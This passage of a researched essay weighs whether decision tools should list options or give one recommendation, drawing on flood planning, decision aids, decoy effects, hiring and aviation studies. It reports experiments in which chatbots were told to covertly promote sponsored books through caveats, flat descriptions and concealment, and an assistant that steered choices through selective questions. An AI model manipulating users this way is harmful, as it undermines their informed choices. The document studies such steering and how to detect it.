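The page would also show where the costs come from, give the hydrologists' range for p, and state that the figures do not include the value of the old quarter. A councillor who wants the wall would have to argue that a high rise is unlikely, or that the wall has a benefit missing from the table. The council could later use the same page as a record of its reasons.

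### Pareto sets and weighted sums

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose the two goals are a low cost if the rise is low and a low cost if it is high. The wetlands then dominate a plan that costs 60 with a low rise and 72 with a high one, because they are cheaper in both cases. Removing the dominated plans leaves the Pareto set, which here includes the wall, the wetlands and relocation.

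A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results to find one winner. Expected cost is a weighted sum in which the weights are 1 − p and p. Some plans in the Pareto set never win, whatever the weights. For example, a lower wall might cost 50 with a low rise and 85 with a high one. No other plan dominates it, but it is cheaper than the full wall only if p is above 0.4, and cheaper than the wetlands only if p is below 0.25, so it never has the lowest expected cost. It would be the natural choice for a council that can't spend more than 50 if the rise is low and wants to limit the damage if it is high, but a system that relied on weighted sums would never recommend it.

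Weighted sums also let a very good score on one goal make up for a terrible score on another, which people may not accept. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, interviewed 11 people with a stake in the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum, a German campus that uses as much energy as about 12,000 households. Most of them rejected this kind of compensation when they compared hypothetical plans. The researchers therefore combined the scores with a different formula:

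value = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + …)^(1/γ)

Each v is a plan's score on one goal, from 0 to 1, and each w is the goal's weight. With γ = 1 this is a weighted sum, while a lower γ penalises uneven scores. Suppose plan A scores 1.0 on cost and 0.1 on emissions, plan B scores 0.5 on both, and the two goals have equal weight. The weighted sum favours A, by 0.55 to 0.50. With γ = 0.2, the value that Bergup and colleagues used, B scores higher, by 0.50 to 0.36, so the ranking depends on a choice of formula that most users of a decision support system would not think to ask about.

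### Modelling to generate alternatives

A Pareto set covers only the goals in the model. If the model leaves out the old quarter, a plan that costs slightly more but saves the quarter looks dominated, and the councillors never see it. Modelling to generate alternatives is a way round this. It has three steps:

1. Find the cheapest plan.
2. Decide how much extra cost is acceptable. This allowance is the slack.
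3. Search within that limit for plans that differ as much as possible, such as one with as much solar power as possible and one with as little as possible.

People can then judge the plans on goals that the model leaves out, but the slack affects which plans they see. At p = 0.4, the cheapest flood plan is the wetlands at 61. A slack of 10% sets the limit at 67.1, which admits the wall at 64 but excludes relocation at 69.8. A slack of 15% admits all three, so whoever sets the slack decides whether the council hears about relocation.

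Plans can also differ in ways that matter only to engineers. Bergup and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking the 11 people what they cared about before generating any plans. Their goals included running costs, land use and the difficulty of getting permits. The model then searched for plans that relied heavily on the technologies that most affected each goal, and for plans that avoided them. With slack of up to 30%, this produced 691 plans, including the cheapest. The method gave a wider range of plans than varying one technology at a time on four goals, including investment cost and the amount of campus land needed. On most of the others, the simpler method covered nearly the whole range.

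Because 691 appraisals are too many to read, Bergup and colleagues ranked the plans separately for each person, using that person's weights. No plan came first for everyone. People with similar rankings did not belong to the same institutional groups, so consulting one representative of each group could have been misleading. One person gave no weight to having diverse energy sources because more technologies would require more staff, although most planners would assume that diversity is a benefit.

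### What residents of an Arctic town chose

Researchers have rarely shown generated plans to the people who would live with them. Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, did so in Longyearbyen, a settlement on Norway's Svalbard archipelago that is moving away from coal. They calculated 56,050 workable energy systems costing up to 125% more than the cheapest. In March 2024, 126 residents, about 5% of the population, used sliders to choose how much to invest in wind, solar power, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. The tool blocked unworkable combinations and immediately showed how each choice affected emissions, prices and the system's vulnerability. It marked the cheapest design but started each person at a random one.

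Most residents invested heavily in solar power and hydrogen storage, which the cheapest design left out because they were too expensive. When asked about their priorities, 69% named emissions, 49% vulnerability and 47% the price of electricity. Those who named a priority generally designed systems that did better on it, except for heating prices. A single recommendation based on cost would therefore have missed much of what the residents wanted.

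However, their designs cost on average 81% more than the cheapest one. When the researchers asked residents directly how much extra they would accept, the average answer was 26% and the median 15%. Vågerö and colleagues question how well people understood the extra cost and who they thought would pay it. The generous limit of 125% also made it easy to choose an expensive design. Showing people a cost evidently doesn't ensure that they take it into account, and an option appraisal could have the same problem. No group in Longyearbyen received a recommendation, so we can't tell from this study whether one would have led to choices the residents liked more or less.

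### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

The flood calculation assumes two futures with known costs, but planners often face deep uncertainty. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for situations in which people can't settle on the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes.

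In robust decision making, analysts and the people affected first list the goals, possible actions, uncertainties and the relationships between them. A computer then tests each plan in many possible futures. According to *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026), the method needs no probabilities for its inputs and is used to find plans that do acceptably well with little regret. Analysts then search for the combinations of conditions in which a promising plan does worse than its rivals, a step that *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) calls scenario discovery.

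The wetlands are the promising plan for the town. Their cost of 70 with a high rise assumes that the new marsh plants take root and slow the water. At p = 0.4, the wetlands remain the cheapest plan until this cost passes 77.5, an overrun of only 11%. By maximum regret, they remain the best of the original three plans until the cost passes 97. The councillors can now ask an ecologist whether a poor marsh could push the cost above 77.5, a question that a recommendation to restore the wetlands would not have raised.

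*YUKTI* (2026) describes a way to score each option on this. The system draws many sets of assumptions at random and counts how often each option is both feasible and in the Pareto set. An option that passes in 900 of 1,000 draws scores 0.9. However, an option can score highly just by being extreme. Doing nothing, for example, would cost the town less in construction than any other plan, so no plan could dominate it if construction spending were one of the goals. It would score 1.0 even if it left every house exposed. *YUKTI* then selects a compromise from the higher-scoring options by measuring how close each comes to the best value on every goal. This step produces a single recommendation again, and its measure of closeness is another assumption that an appraisal should disclose.

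### What language models add when they write the options

All of these methods need someone to think of the goals and possible actions first. Pei and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT 5.2 Instant could help with this. Given a problem described in ordinary language, it listed possible actions, goals and uncertainties, looked at the problem from several points of view and wrote a working computer model. It produced acceptable results for two hypothetical problems after a few rounds of human checking and correction. One was a well-known exercise about pollution in a lake, with a published solution that ChatGPT had probably seen in training. The other, about a wind-power company's bids in an electricity market, was a better test because earlier studies had modelled it in different ways. Pei and colleagues recommend language models for first drafts, partly because they can suggest viewpoints that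 a planning team would overlook.

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 moral dilemmas with two possible actions and added a compromise and a "reframed" option that changed the terms of the conflict. People chose one of the two new options about 60% of the time, and often preferred the compromise to either original action. People who preferred a new option would have had to settle for something they liked less if they had seen only the original pair. In safety dilemmas, however, people rarely chose the added options.

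Evaluators generally preferred the options written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 to those written by people. The models' options also met the researchers' structural and ethical criteria better, but were less feasible in practice. In a planning tool, an attractive option that can't be carried out wastes the council's time and makes the realistic ones look worse.

Using the same kind of system to write the options and to choose between them may also bias the choice. When Choi and colleagues asked 15 language models to choose, the models picked an added option 82% of the time if GPT-5 had written it and 41% of the time if a person had. When people chose, the two rates differed by only about two percentage points. The GPT-5 options and the human ones belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the models' gap. But if authorship also matters, a language model asked to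 rank the town's plans might favour those written by AI over a resident's proposal, even if the residents would not.

Language models may also produce lists with little variety. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared the base version of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, with a version trained further to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. The base version's answers to open-ended requests were about three times as diverse, but the further-trained version's answers scored about six times as high for quality. Chatbots have usually had such training, so five suggestions from one of them could amount to two or three ideas in different words. Modelling to generate alternatives has an advantage here because it is designed to look for options that differ.

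### Patient decision aids

By far the largest body of trials on laying out options comes from medicine and mostly predates current AI systems. A patient decision aid explains the decision, describes the options with their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out what matters to them, so it is very similar to an option appraisal. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), the latest review of these aids by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials involved 71 decisions, including cancer screening, heart treatment and joint replacement.

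| Outcome, compared with usual care | Effect of decision aids | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Choice that matches the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Feeling unclear about values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
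| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | 21 |

If 40 in 100 patients would make a choice that matched their values under usual care, about 70 in 100 would do so with an aid. The reviewers have moderate confidence in this result and high confidence in the others. Feeling uninformed and unclear about values are two parts of decisional conflict, a standard measure of how torn or unsure people feel about a choice. Patients with aids felt no more or less regret afterwards than those without. Using an aid during a consultation made it 1.5 minutes longer.

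These results do not show that options work better than a recommendation. The trials compared aids with usual care, which could mean general information, a summary of clinical guidelines, a leaflet on another subject or nothing at all. Patients who receive information about their condition will know more than patients who receive none. Some patients in usual care probably heard a doctor's recommendation, but the review doesn't separate them from the rest. To compare the formats, researchers would have to give both groups the same facts and add a recommendation for only one group.

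### When a doctor recommends one treatment

A few experiments come close to this. In *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020) asked 201 people, nearly all students, to imagine they had torn a knee ligament. Surgery and physiotherapy work equally well for most people with this injury. The participants read about both treatments and marked their preference on a scale from 1 (surgery) to 7 (physiotherapy). They then watched a video in which a doctor explained the treatments again, told them to follow their own preferences, and recommended one treatment.

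Before the video, the two groups had similar preferences. Afterwards, people who heard a recommendation for surgery averaged 3.5 and those who heard one for physiotherapy averaged 5.6. About 30% said the recommendation was the main reason for their choice. People became more certain and satisfied when the doctor agreed with their earlier attitude than when the doctor disagreed. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that patients may assume the doctor knows something they don't. Following the advice is reasonable under that assumption, but here the assumption would have been wrong.

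Advice can influence people even when they have good reason to doubt it. In *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002) gave 102 volunteers scenarios in which one treatment was obviously best for their health. The doctor in each scenario either recommended that treatment, recommended against it or gave no advice. The recommendations still significantly influenced the volunteers' choices.

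The effect may be weaker when the doctor only hints at a preference. Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues (2021), in *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, showed 684 people a video of a doctor describing two treatments. In half of the videos, the doctor also mentioned having very good experiences with one of them. On a scale from 0 (preferring the doctor's favourite) to 10 (preferring the other treatment), people who heard this averaged 4.7 and those who didn't averaged 5.3. Both groups felt they had as much room to take part in the decision, so people may not notice that a doctor's preference has narrowed their choice. However, the doctor who expressed a preference also mentioned an extra advantage of that treatment, which could explain some of the small shift.

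In all three experiments, people made hypothetical choices about advice from a human doctor. Pieterse and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant to designers of option appraisals, because everyone heard about both options and only some people also heard which one the doctor favoured. It suggests that marking one plan as the favourite and praising it could sway some councillors towards it, even when they have the full appraisal.

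### Should experts map the options or give advice?

Scholars of science and politics have argued about this for years. Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, contrasts the "issue advocate", who tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred outcome, with the "honest broker", who clarifies or expands it. A travel website is Pielke's example of an honest broker, since it tells people where they could go and not where they should. (It also decides which flights to list first, and the order can steer people too.)

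Pielke considers open advocacy healthy in a democracy but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts present a political preference as if it followed from the science. "Build the flood wall" comes close to this if it relies on an undisclosed value for p and leaves out what the old quarter is worth, even if nobody meant to hide anything. The expert's right role also depends on the situation, since people need different help when a tornado is approaching than in a national debate about abortion. Pielke also thinks one person can rarely be an honest broker on a political issue, because everyone has biases and gaps in their knowledge, and recommends committees instead. The same concern applies to a council that gets all its options from one language model.

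Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, want experts to be "mapmakers" who chart several policy routes and leave the choice to politicians. Their model is partly in use at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They go further than Pielke by arguing that people can't settle their goals before looking for the best means, because learning what the means would do can change the goals. Suppose a government wants to limit warming to 2°C as cheaply as possible, and the best means is to grow crops for fuel. If this would raise food prices, the government has to add food security to its goals and may reconsider the 2°C target. A single recommendation would skip this step. Edenhofer and Kowarsch add that politicians who have seen several workable routes can no longer claim that science left them no choice.

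The strongest objection is that someone has to choose which routes to map. Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept this, quoting the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They propose involving politicians and other affected people in the choice, and making sure the routes reflect opposing values.

In *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, Mahony describes criticism of the IPCC's scenarios for limiting warming. Many of them relied on burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground, a technology that was unproven at scale. The scenarios did not tell governments to use it, but it has increasingly appeared in national plans since. Critics say the IPCC became a "corridor-maker" because its economic models included only routes that looked affordable and left out more radical ones, such as giving up economic growth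 as a goal. Mahony argues that the line between informing a decision and prescribing one is not fixed, so experts and governments have to keep negotiating it.

Experts can also say too little. In *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, Frisch (2020) criticises scientists who hedge their conclusions to avoid value judgements, and argues that this can break a "no-passing-the-buck" principle. In the town's case, a hydrologist who thinks p is about 0.4 should say so, because an appraisal that listed the costs for both futures but omitted p would leave the councillors to guess the number they are least qualified to estimate.

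The objection about choosing the routes applies at least as strongly to recommendations. A system that recommends the wall has also drawn up a list of plans, but shows only one. The particular danger of an option appraisal is that it looks complete. Its designers can reduce this danger by stating who proposed the options, what cost limit they applied and which plans they dropped. The councillors could then see that someone had considered a tidal barrier, and ask why it was dropped.

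## Can a list of options steer people as strongly as a recommendation?

A council that sees three flood plans can still end up choosing the one the list's author wanted. The author decides the order of the plans, whether one is already ticked, which alternatives appear beside the favoured plan, how warmly the text describes it, and what to leave out. Some of these choices have little effect, while others can influence people about as much as an explicit recommendation.

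### Order and defaults

Putting an option first is the simplest way to favour it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this on 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book they expected to receive. The researchers secretly labelled a random one in five books as sponsored, so people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time by chance. People picked one 22.4% of the time when a search engine put these books at the top of each page, which is not significantly above chance. They picked one 26.8% of the time when a chatbot placed these books first in a row of neutrally described suggestions, which is significantly above chance but a small effect.

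A default, the option people get if they do nothing, can steer them much more strongly than listing an option first. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they counted as donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed in, and when there was no default, 79% agreed. People could change the default answer with one click. Designers who preselect the most likely option therefore probably influence people far more than designers who list it first.

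### Adding a third option

A decoy is an option that few people choose but that makes a similar, better option look good. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, offered students $6 or an elegant Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. Another group could also choose an unattractive pen from a lesser-known brand. Only 2% wanted it, but 46% now took the Cross pen. The increase could be due to chance (p < 0.10), but the same researchers found larger shifts with other products:

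| Product | Choice of two | Choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave ovens | Emerson 57%, smaller Panasonic 43% | Emerson 27%, smaller Panasonic 60%, larger Panasonic 13% |
| Cameras | $170 model 50%, $240 model 50% | $170 model 22%, $240 model 57%, $470 model 21% |
| Cassette players | $40 model 51%, $150 model 49% | $40 model 9%, $65 model 48%, $150 model 43% |

The larger Panasonic microwave acted as a decoy. It was 10% off, while the other two ovens were 35% off, so it looked like a poor deal beside the smaller Panasonic. Most people chose the Emerson before the decoy was added and the smaller Panasonic afterwards, although neither of those ovens had changed.

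Adding a $470 camera to the list made the $240 model the middle option and raised its share among people who chose one of the two cheaper cameras from 50% to 72%. Simonson and Tversky suggest that people compare the options with one another and give more weight to disadvantages than to advantages. This helps the middle option because its disadvantages are all small, while an extreme option has a large one.

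The result was much the same when everyone looked at five cameras before choosing from two or three. This weakens the defence that these shoppers were reasonably using the third camera to learn what cameras usually cost. Adding a third option doesn't always make the middle one more popular. In several choices between quality and price, it mainly made people less likely to choose the cheapest option.

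*The Limits of Attraction* (2014) questions whether decoys matter much outside experiments, because they usually fail when people can taste the drink or see a photograph of the hotel room instead of reading a quality score. Simonson and Tversky did find an effect with paper towels and tissues that people could handle. An option appraisal, however, is largely a table of numbers, which is the format in which decoys work best.

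Suppose someone who wants the flood wall adds a second wall to the council's table, costing £45 million if the sea rises a little and £110 million if it rises a lot. The original wall is cheaper in both futures, at £40 million and £100 million. The wetlands, at £55 million and £70 million, are cheaper than the second wall only if the sea rises a lot. The second wall is therefore a decoy for the first. A system that removes dominated plans would delete it, but would keep a decoy that was slightly better than the original wall on some minor goal. Councillors could also still choose the wetlands because they fall between the wall and relocation in both futures.

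Even an option that nobody can choose may influence people. In an experiment Simonson and Tversky describe, people chose between two calculator batteries, one lasting 12 hours and the other lasting 14 hours but more likely to corrode. When the list also included an unavailable 10-hour battery, 34% chose the 14-hour one. When the unavailable battery lasted 16 hours instead, 60% did. This complicates the advice to tell councillors which plans the designers dropped. Showing a very expensive rejected plan beside the others could make relocation look moderate, so it may be better to list rejected plans separately.

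### Leaving something out

Leaving an option off a list can steer even people whose preferences are perfectly consistent. In the cassette-player experiment, 9% of people chose the $40 model when all three models were offered, and 51% did when the $65 model was left out. Many of the extra buyers may have wanted the $65 model and settled for the nearest substitute. People given the shorter list might never learn that a better option existed.

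A system can also steer people through the questions it asks or leaves out. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulated a shopping assistant that asks the customer a question before a language model picks a product. The model picked the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases after a neutral question, and in 28 after a question meant to favour that product. All 12 changed choices left the simulated customer worse off. The experiment had no human shoppers, so it shows only that the method could work. In the town's case, a system that asked how soon the work must finish, but not about the old quarter, could favour the wall while keeping every plan on the list.

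### Option Two

Officials used these methods long before AI. Henry Kissinger, US President Richard Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state, describes one in a memoir excerpt in Time's *Special Section*. He writes that a government department required to offer a choice will typically present "two absurd alternatives as straw men bracketing its preferred option". A president who knew nothing could therefore satisfy every department by always choosing Option Two, the middle one.

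Kissinger also describes the dangers of a single recommendation. A president who defers too much to a formal consensus, as Kissinger thought Dwight Eisenhower had, can only approve or reject one course of action, and has no alternative after rejecting it. A president given three options, two of them absurd, is in the same position but may feel that they have made a choice. Kissinger competed with these departments for influence, so he may have exaggerated how often they presented such lists.

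President Barack Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan is a better-documented case. According to HuffPost, Obama had asked for a range of options but felt that military advisers were steering him towards one outcome. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Bob Woodward's book *Obama's Wars* describes a choice between two military alternatives that differed mainly in the number of extra troops. Some officials had expected a figure between 10,000 and 40,000. In a New York Times report quoted by the Progressive Policy Institute, one of them said there was no option of 25,000 because "it would have been too tempting."

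The steering did not fully succeed, since Obama eventually sent about 30,000 troops. The options were also narrow partly because he had ruled out withdrawal early on. But unlike most people who ask a chatbot for three suggestions, a president has a staff who can demand more options and months in which to do it.

### When AI writes the list

In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when the researchers told the chatbots to promote those books, compared with 26.8% when the chatbots only listed them first. People still saw several books and made their own choice.

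Much of the difference seems to come from how the chatbots described the non-sponsored books. They attached caveats or warnings to these books far more often than to sponsored ones, and frequently gave them flat descriptions. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Caveats and flat descriptions predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored book did. However, the chatbots decided when to use each technique, so this doesn't prove that the techniques caused the choices.

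In this group, 22% of people noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbots to hide what they were doing, 15% noticed bias and 41% still chose a sponsored book, about twice the rate expected by chance.

No group received a single recommended book, so the experiment can't show which format steers people more. As a rough comparison, the promoted books gained 41 percentage points over chance, while a bare recommendation to reject an application moved evaluators at MIT Solve by about 20 points. People may be easier to sway when choosing a book, which is a matter of taste with little at stake. Still, a list written to promote one option can have at least as large an effect as some bare recommendations.

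A language model can also skew a list without being told to. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied bias in where models put the right answer when they write multiple-choice questions. The models' internal activity while processing the question helped to predict that position before the options appeared. The order of an AI-written list may therefore have little to do with the merits of the options.

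Models are also biased when they read lists, which matters when they draw up shortlists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favoured early options more strongly as the list grew. This held even with the numbering reversed, so the models were responding to the order of the options and not just to low numbers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias was concentrated in choices between two options of similar value. The order of the files might therefore make little difference to an outstanding job applicant, but it could decide between two applicants close to the cutoff. Decoys may also influence the result. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) reports this effect in models choosing between candidates, and notes that earlier research had found it in human recruiters.

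### Shortlists in hiring

Most employers that use AI in hiring have a person review its suggestions before rejecting anyone. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well this review protects applicants from a biased system. They gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Two were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth candidate was unqualified. The screen showed which candidates the AI recommended.

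For well-paid jobs, people without AI recommendations chose both white candidates and one other 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the two white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only two of the others. Everyone could see all five CVs, so seeing the alternatives did very little to weaken the recommendation's effect. Some people who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them.

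The candidates were about equally good, so an individual reviewer lost little by using the AI to break the tie. But if thousands of reviewers break ties the same way, one group of applicants will lose nearly every time. People might resist the AI's influence more when the candidates it favours are visibly worse, but this experiment did not test that.

### Do long lists overwhelm people?

Listing every option could prevent omissions, but people may struggle to choose from a very long list. The best-known evidence for this "choice overload" comes from Iyengar and Lepper (2000), who set up a tasting stall in a grocery shop with either 24 jams or six. The larger display attracted 60% of passers-by and the smaller one 40%. Of those who stopped, 3% bought jam after seeing the larger display and 30% after seeing the smaller one. That works out at about two buyers per 100 passers-by with 24 jams,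 and 12 with six.

Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 of them and found an average effect close to zero, with wide variation between studies. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) found that overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, when the task was difficult, or when people did not yet know what they wanted. All three conditions could apply to residents choosing between a wall and relocation, so the near-zero average is weak evidence that they would avoid overload.

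Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Decisions with ChatGPT*, found that people reacted well to much longer lists if they believed ChatGPT had written them. In one experiment, people imagined asking for popular songs and saw a list of three, 30 or 60. Their average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.74, 4.97 and 5.17 respectively. In another, people planned an imaginary trip to Kyoto using suggestions from either ChatGPT or a well-travelled friend:

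| Places suggested | Intention to visit, ChatGPT | Intention to visit, friend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.84 | 5.64 |
| 20 | 5.05 | 5.80 |
| 70 | 5.28 | 5.24 |

People's intention to visit rose as ChatGPT's list got longer, but fell when a friend suggested 70 places. Kim and colleagues think people regard a long list from ChatGPT as more accurate. But the effects were small, and the difference between three and 70 places from ChatGPT narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). A further experiment found no significant difference between ChatGPT lists of 10 and 60 items, which suggests that people mainly dislike very short lists.

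People may also dislike having AI shorten a list for them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments in which travellers used ChatGPT to narrow down its first set of suggestions, and report that the narrowing had a negative effect. A planning tool that cuts dozens of options to three could therefore annoy people even if the three are well chosen.

None of this shows that people choose better from long lists. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate imaginary lists, and nobody faced the consequences of a choice. The choices also differ, because a tourist can visit several places in Kyoto but the town can afford only one flood defence. Very long lists have done poorly where researchers have measured accuracy. For example, people labelling images were barely more accurate when given sets of about 91 labels.

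Satisfaction is also a poor way to detect steering. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people could swap their chosen book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. A town that measured only residents' satisfaction with their choice would not find out that someone had steered it. The people in the experiment may have been just as happy with a sponsored book, in which case the steering did them little harm.

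### How to detect a biased list

The easiest way to test for an order effect is to shuffle the options and ask again. If a model ranks the same ten applicants differently when their files arrive in a new order, the order influenced the ranking. Repeating this many times and averaging the results should reduce the bias. Shuffling is less useful for people reading a short list, because order has only a small effect on them. It also doesn't change which option is in the middle on cost, since the wetlands plan falls between the other two wherever it appears on the page.

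Removing one option at a time makes it easier to detect the influence of decoys and middle options. A councillor who prefers the wall when comparing it only with the wetlands, but prefers the wetlands when relocation is also listed, has reason to reconsider. Simonson and Tversky used this comparison to find the effects, but they mostly showed the different lists to different groups of people. One person who sees both lists may just repeat their first answer. The method also quickly becomes tedious, since three options make three pairs and ten make 45.

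The evidence that a "none of these" option protects people from bad lists is discouraging. In the pen experiment, keeping the $6 amounted to choosing "none of these", and the share of people who kept it fell from 64% to 52% when the ugly pen was added. In Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's image experiment, people were less accurate when they could reject the listed answers. The option may still help designers, because if many people pick it, the list is probably missing something they want.

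People could also write down their own options before they see the AI's. This should help most when the AI leaves an option out, since a councillor who has already thought of a tidal barrier will notice that it is missing. There is little direct evidence for this. The closest is a study by Layton and colleagues, in which airline pilots looked at the storm more carefully when they had to sketch their own routes.

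Warnings seem to help less than one would hope. Salvi and colleagues told one group that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", but 55.5% chose one, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without a warning. Wilson and colleagues had some people take a test of unconscious racial associations before reading the CVs. Selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job rose by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

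Checking the text of the list looks more promising. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots described sponsored and other books in almost the same style when they had no instruction to persuade. When they were told to persuade, a simple program could tell the descriptions apart by counting the words and caveats given to each book. Chatbots that hid their intentions were harder to detect, but they still wrote 29 more words about sponsored books than about the others. The council could run the same check on its appraisal, and require equal space and the same headings for every plan.

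Checking the text of a list can't reveal options that were left out. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a hiring prototype that shows recruiters a second table beside the usual ranked list, made up of candidates whose rank is especially uncertain. Recruiters can choose how many of these candidates to see. This would give some applicants near the cutoff another chance if recruiters read the second table, but it could not help anyone the system had confidently ranked too low.

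## When does one recommendation serve people better?

A person who gets several options needs time to compare them and may pick the wrong one. A single recommendation might therefore be better when there is very little time, when one option is clearly superior, when the system is much more reliable than its user, or when an organisation makes many routine decisions.

### Seconds to avoid a collision

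Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS that first gives pilots information and then a command. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS shows where it is and sounds a warning, usually 20 to 48 seconds before the two would be closest. If the danger continues, TCAS commands one manoeuvre, such as a climb, with 15 to 35 seconds left. Pilots should respond to the command within about five seconds.

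The crews have almost no time to compare options, and they also need to coordinate their choices. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height. Either crew can safely climb if the other descends. If each crew chose independently and was equally likely to climb or descend, they would go the same way half the time. A screen that listed "climb" and "descend" as equally good would be accurate but wouldn't help them coordinate. The two aircraft's systems therefore exchange signals, so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

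In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, had instructed the crew of a Russian airliner to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft also descended, as their own TCAS had instructed. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller disagrees.

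The same reasoning applies whenever having everyone follow the same plan matters more than which plan it is. Two police officers at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge during a flood evacuation need one instruction about who goes first. The reasoning doesn't apply to a doctor treating one patient, for whom the main advantage of a recommendation is speed. Speed helps only if the advice is usually right. In Sarter and Schroeder's study, pilots handled icing worse with inaccurate commands than with no aid.

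### Two minutes in a trauma bay

In the trauma-care experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 35 clinicians had about two minutes for each of 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. They had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. After a recording described the child's condition, they had 30 more seconds to answer.

Participants had no AI support for three cases. For another three, a screen collected the important facts as the recording played and highlighted anything abnormal. For the other six, the same screen also recommended for or against each treatment once the recording ended. Nine of those 12 recommendations were right.

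Only the screen with recommendations was significantly better than no AI, raising the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.8. It was not significantly better than the information alone (p = 0.15). The clinicians took about the same time in all three conditions.

The timing of the answers casts some doubt on whether the recommendations caused the improvement. This is how often the clinicians' final answers were right:

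| | Answered during the recording | Answered afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The two AI screens were identical until the recording ended, so the recommendations themselves can't have caused the gap between 55% and 64%. Clinicians who expected a recommendation may have left their harder decisions until it appeared, or the gap may be due to chance. Among answers given after the recording, when the screens differed, the gap was only three points.

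The recommendations helped clinicians correct some mistakes. Clinicians who had already chosen a wrong answer switched in 15 of 66 cases after seeing a correct recommendation, while those who had chosen a right answer switched in only two of 31 after seeing a wrong one. These numbers are small, but they suggest that experts who have already formed a view can use advice selectively. In about a third of decisions, however, the clinicians had moved on before the recommendation appeared.

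A real hospital would find it hard to choose the best moment. An early recommendation relies on less information and is more likely to be wrong, while a late one may arrive after the team has started preparing blood. (Regulators may also treat software for urgent medical decisions more strictly.)

### Advice first or own answer first?

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested the timing of advice. People recruited online used a set of rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens based on their symptoms. Some saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation immediately. Others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI's recommendations averaged 0.70.

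In an experiment with 316 people, a clock created time pressure by counting down from 60 seconds for each alien, although people could continue after it reached zero. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice first were faster than those who answered before seeing it, and their scores were not significantly different, but they copied more of the AI's wrong or inferior answers. Without the clock, the two groups did not differ significantly in score, speed or over-reliance.

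An earlier experiment with 159 people shows what this could mean when patients are queuing. These are the averages with the clock running, and the last column is a rough calculation from them:

| | Score per alien | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance | Total score in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.59 | 41 | | 17 |
| Advice first | 0.72 | 39 | 56% | 22 |
| Own answer first | 0.75 | 56 | 42% | 16 |

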